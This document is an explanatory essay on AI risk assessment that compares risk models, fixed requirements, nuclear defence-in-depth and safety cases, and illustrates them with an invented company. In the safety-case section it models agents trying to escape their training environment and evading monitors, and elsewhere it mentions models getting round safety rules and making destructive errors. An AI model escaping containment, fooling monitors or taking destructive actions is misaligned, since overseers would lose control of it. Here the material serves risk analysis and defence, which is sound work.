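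How badly one framework misleads also depends on the question. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who pointed out that many current AI risk models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios and therefore give something like a lower bound. A lower bound can be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Suppose the company's model omits a pathway that costs $5 million a year. Halving the failure rate of access control still saves $500,000, as long as it has no effect on the missing pathway, so the omission doesn't change the comparison with other purchases. But if a regulator asks whether the expected loss is below $2 million a year, a reviewer relying on the model would wrongly say yes, because the missing pathway alone exceeds that limit.

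## What should reviewers be given instead of one figure?

Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to a single total: several risk models, fixed requirements that apply regardless of the models' results, and a structured argument that uses the risk model as one piece of evidence. They correct different mistakes, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for all three, but each adds work.

### Several models for several questions

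The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were moving towards agreement that AI risk assessment will need several models. One reason is that reviewers ask different questions, and a model good enough for choosing between safeguards may be too optimistic for checking a limit.

If the invented company took the most pessimistic plausible value for every uncertain input, its expected loss would be about $10.2 million a year, so it couldn't show a regulator that the loss was below $2 million. But those values would be a bad guide to spending. Halving access control's failure rate would appear to be worth $5 million a year, when the central estimate is $500,000, so the company might pay far too much for it.

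Even the $10.2 million is not a true upper bound, because nobody has objective criteria for when a list of scenarios is long enough, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

Using several models also helps because nobody knows which assumptions are right. Analysts can build an ensemble, a set of models of the same risk with different structures or inputs. Suppose the expected loss from theft is $1 million a year in one model and $8 million in another, but access control is the safeguard most worth improving in both. The company can act on that ranking without knowing which estimate is right. If the rankings differ, the analysts know which assumptions to investigate.

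Combining the results is harder. Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well:

combined estimate = (weight of model 1 × its estimate) + (weight of model 2 × its estimate) + …

Reviewers should see the results of divergent models separately until there is a good way to combine them, a question Jackson and colleagues leave open. Averaging the two theft models gives $4.5 million with equal weights and $1.7 million with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Weather forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so the weights would be guesses. An average of $4.5 million would also hide the disagreement that made the second model worth building.

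Agreement between models can mislead too, because models that rely on the same experts or benchmark can all be wrong together. Jackson and colleagues see a particular danger when analysts use AI models in place of human experts, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system the analysts are assessing.

The main drawback is upkeep. Workshop participants thought analysts should update a risk model whenever the evidence changes substantially, such as when a developer releases a much more capable AI model. They also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up, and every extra risk model adds work.

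### Requirements that apply whatever the probability

Engineers can also set requirements without estimating how likely an accident is. In a deterministic safety analysis, they choose a limited list of severe accidents, assume bad conditions, and check whether the system would withstand each one. For a reactor, they might assume a sudden loss of coolant together with the worst single failure of a safety system. The reactor passes that test only if the emergency cooling would still protect the core.

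Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine this approach with probabilities:

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plants must withstand a fixed list of severe accidents | PRA covers thousands of accident sequences |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Safety managers rate the likelihood and severity of hazards |
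| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests, such as a severe recession | Banks estimate the chance of large losses |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score the severity of known software flaws, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Some analysts simulate annual losses in money |
| Submarines | The US Navy requires verifiable evidence that a hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers estimate probabilities mainly for new technologies |

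The submarine programme goes furthest, rejecting PRA as evidence for certification because nobody can verify the probabilities. The cybersecurity example is the weakest because a severity score provides no guarantee.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI governance should also combine the two approaches. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms can't happen. The comparison with aviation supports fixed requirements better than it supports requiring zero probability, because an aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still crash after losing both.

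They also accept that AI developers can't yet supply such proofs. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list every possible accident, it may get around a safety rule, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

Developers can set fixed requirements for the equipment around a model much sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff moved them to the more secure systems. Under a rule like this, developers don't have to estimate the chance of an escape from each job.

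Bloomfield and Rushby explain that civil aviation allows no single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. This rule is especially useful for non-redundant safeguards. The invented company would break it, because access control is the only barrier to theft of its model. That would be true whether access control's failure probability was 0.1 or 0.001, so the experts' disagreement wouldn't affect the result. The company could meet the rule by adding monitoring and a staff response that can stop a theft in progress, provided that no single fault could disable both this new barrier and access control.

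The rule's wording would allow a second barrier that works only 1 time in 100, so the company still needs probabilities to judge whether the barrier is good enough. The rule also depends on someone noticing the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with the MCAS flight-control software, where the safety analysis had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

Fixed requirements can also waste money. Applying the single-fault rule to destructive agent errors would require a second check on the agent's commands. If that check cost $100,000 a year, it would cost five times as much as the errors it was meant to prevent. The company should apply the rule only to the most serious harms, so someone has to decide which harms those are.

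### The nuclear debate over defence in depth

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about how much protection to require when a calculation suggests that less would be enough. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) is a letter to the NRC's chairman. The attached paper, by Sorensen and colleagues, describes two schools of thought.

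Structuralists repeatedly ask what would happen if a barrier failed, and require further protection against that failure. A reactor must therefore have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely an accident seems. Rationalists start with a limit on risk, use PRA to check that the plant meets it, and then add protection to compensate for whatever the calculation leaves uncertain or omits.

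Structuralism had served the industry well, but Sorensen and colleagues thought it had sometimes made regulation too burdensome. Engineers had also missed some important accident sequences until PRA let them look at the plant as a whole. The committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth", which had held up changes such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes.

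A more dangerous weakness of rationalism is that a plant might meet the limit on radioactive releases without any containment, as the committee acknowledged. Suppose the limit is one large release per 100,000 years, and analysts calculate that the core will suffer damage once in 200,000 years. The plant passes even if every case of core damage causes a release. But if core damage is actually 100 times as frequent as they calculated, there will be a release every 2,000 years on average. A containment that works 9 times in 10 would reduce that to one every 20,000 years.

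The committee's preliminary proposal was to take a structuralist approach to the main lines of defence and a rationalist approach to the details. Every plant would need some containment, and PRA would help decide how strong it should be. The committee also wanted to limit the uncertainty in risk estimates, so a plant with a low average estimate but a very wide range would need more protection.

The committee used fire as its example of a detail. Analysts had to guess what share of fires would be large enough to do damage and would start where the cables of redundant systems run close together. The committee suggested strict controls and regular inspections in those places. The risk models left out smoke damage, so regulators might also require barriers against smoke.

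For the invented company, both schools would probably recommend a second barrier against theft. Structuralists would want it because access control is the only one, and rationalists because estimates of its failure rate differ by a factor of 100. They might disagree about whether the rule-based check is enough on its own against agent errors. A rationalist who trusted the test results could accept it, while a structuralist would want another barrier.

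The structuralist case seems stronger for AI than for reactors. A rationalist needs to know roughly how uncertain the calculation is, and the committee admitted that assessing the uncertainties a PRA leaves out would take considerable judgement. AI risk models leave out far more uncertainty. The nuclear industry never fully settled the debate between the two views, and a later NRC historical review still lists several different reasons for defence in depth.

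### Putting the calculation inside a safety case

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as "thieves are very unlikely to steal the model this year", and divides it into smaller claims. An argument connects each claim to its evidence. PRA might support the claim that successful thefts are rare, while a security test might support the claim that outsiders can't reach the model's files.

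Bloomfield and Rushby value safety cases because they help people challenge a decision as well as make it. A reviewer who doubts the experts' estimate for access control can find the claims that depend on it.

Touzet and colleagues warn against using a safety case in place of a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim, while a risk modeller looks for all the ways in which harm could happen. The writer may also replace an untestable claim, such as "this model can't help with a serious cyberattack", with a testable one, such as "this model fails these hacking tests". They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks people trying to show that a system is safe tend to overlook contrary evidence. She would prefer them to try to show that it is unsafe.

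Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most advanced AI. They have three main complaints:

- Most of these cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In aerospace, engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument.
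- Some of them lack arguments. In one published template, evidence alone supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with nothing to explain why the evidence is enough.
- Without systematic risk assessment behind it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

If AI developers leave out the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, the record of those industries is no reason to trust the AI versions. But Feakins and colleagues' own example also gives no way to estimate how often its two safeguards would fail together. To reduce the risk that a model helps with weapons, they suggest training it on human feedback and then training it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both techniques act on the same model, so they may fail on the same requests.

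In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier model training, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. This partly answers the complaint about finished models. The company already had a practical reason to examine training more closely. In August it held back its largest planned training run to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

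A risk model could connect the three parts of such a case. Suppose agents try to break out of their training environment 50 times a year, containment fails 1 time in 100, and monitoring fails to stop 1 escape in 10. The company should then expect one uncontrolled escape in 20 years. Better alignment training would reduce the 50 attempts. An agent clever enough to defeat containment may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitoring fails to stop half of these escapes, the company should expect one every four years. The safety case would therefore have to justify the 1 in 10 figure.

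Safety cases take a lot of work to write and review. Touzet and colleagues expect a robust one for advanced AI to be extremely intricate, so a regulator would need experts with enough time to look for mistakes in it.

### A one-page report for the invented company

A board needs something shorter. The page below keeps the invented company's earlier figures, but the company has now tested its classifier separately from refusal training, so it has to assume how often both fail.

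It starts with a coverage table and a result for each pathway:

| Initiating event | Times a year | Refusal training | Classifier | Rule-based check | Access control | Expected loss a year | Range | Can one barrier's failure cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No effect | No effect | $10,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 | No |
| Destructive agent error | 200 | No effect | No effect | 0.1 | No effect | $20,000 | $10,000 to $35,000 | Yes |
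| Attempt to steal the model | 2 | No effect | No effect | No effect | 0.01 | $1 million | $100,000 to $10 million | Yes |

Reviewers should next see the evidence for each safeguard, graded A to C. Grade A evidence comes from tests under realistic conditions, grade B from tests that differ from real use, and grade C from expert judgement alone.

| Safeguard | Grade | Evidence | When to check it again |
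|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | B | A fixed set of harmful prompts in English | After any retraining of the model |
| Classifier | B | The same prompts, tested separately | When attackers adopt a new method |
| Rule-based check | A | 100 planted errors, of which it missed 10 | When the agent gets new tools |
| Access control | C | Three experts, with estimates from 0.001 to 0.1 | When different people get access to the model's files |

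The dependence assumption is that refusal training and the classifier fail independently, which gives one harmful answer a year. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, there will be 10 a year, costing $100,000. If they overlap as much as possible, there will be 20, costing $200,000. The other pathways have one barrier each, so they need no assumption about dependence.

The page also lists what the analysts have left out:

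- leaks of customers' personal data, against which the company has no safeguard;
- malicious instructions that reach the agent while the rule-based check is out of service;
- a gradual decline in the quality of code review;
- harm to people outside the company if thieves use the stolen model.

Finally, it states that the board may use these figures to compare safeguards but not to show that the total loss is below a limit.

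Parts of this page follow published proposals. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the analysts' confidence in it, so people can see which assumptions new information has overturned. The last column of the coverage table applies the aviation rule about single faults. The general idea resembles Wisakanto and colleagues' report card. The grades, the layout, the list of omissions and all the numbers are illustrations.

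The page has no grand total because its ranges reflect different sources of uncertainty. The range for harmful requests comes from the dependence assumption, the one for agent errors from the small number of tests, and the one for theft from disagreement among experts.

A longer version could show that disagreement in full. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by Paté-Cornell that puts a single best estimate at level 3 and a set of risk curves, which can show how much experts disagree, at level 5. For the invented company, the chance of losing at least $50 million in a year would be 0.2%, 2% or 19%, depending on which expert is right.

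The company should not publish the whole page, because it would show thieves that access control is the only barrier. Workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. The company could tell the public that theft accounts for most of the expected loss and that the estimate rests on expert judgement, while giving the regulator the full coverage table.
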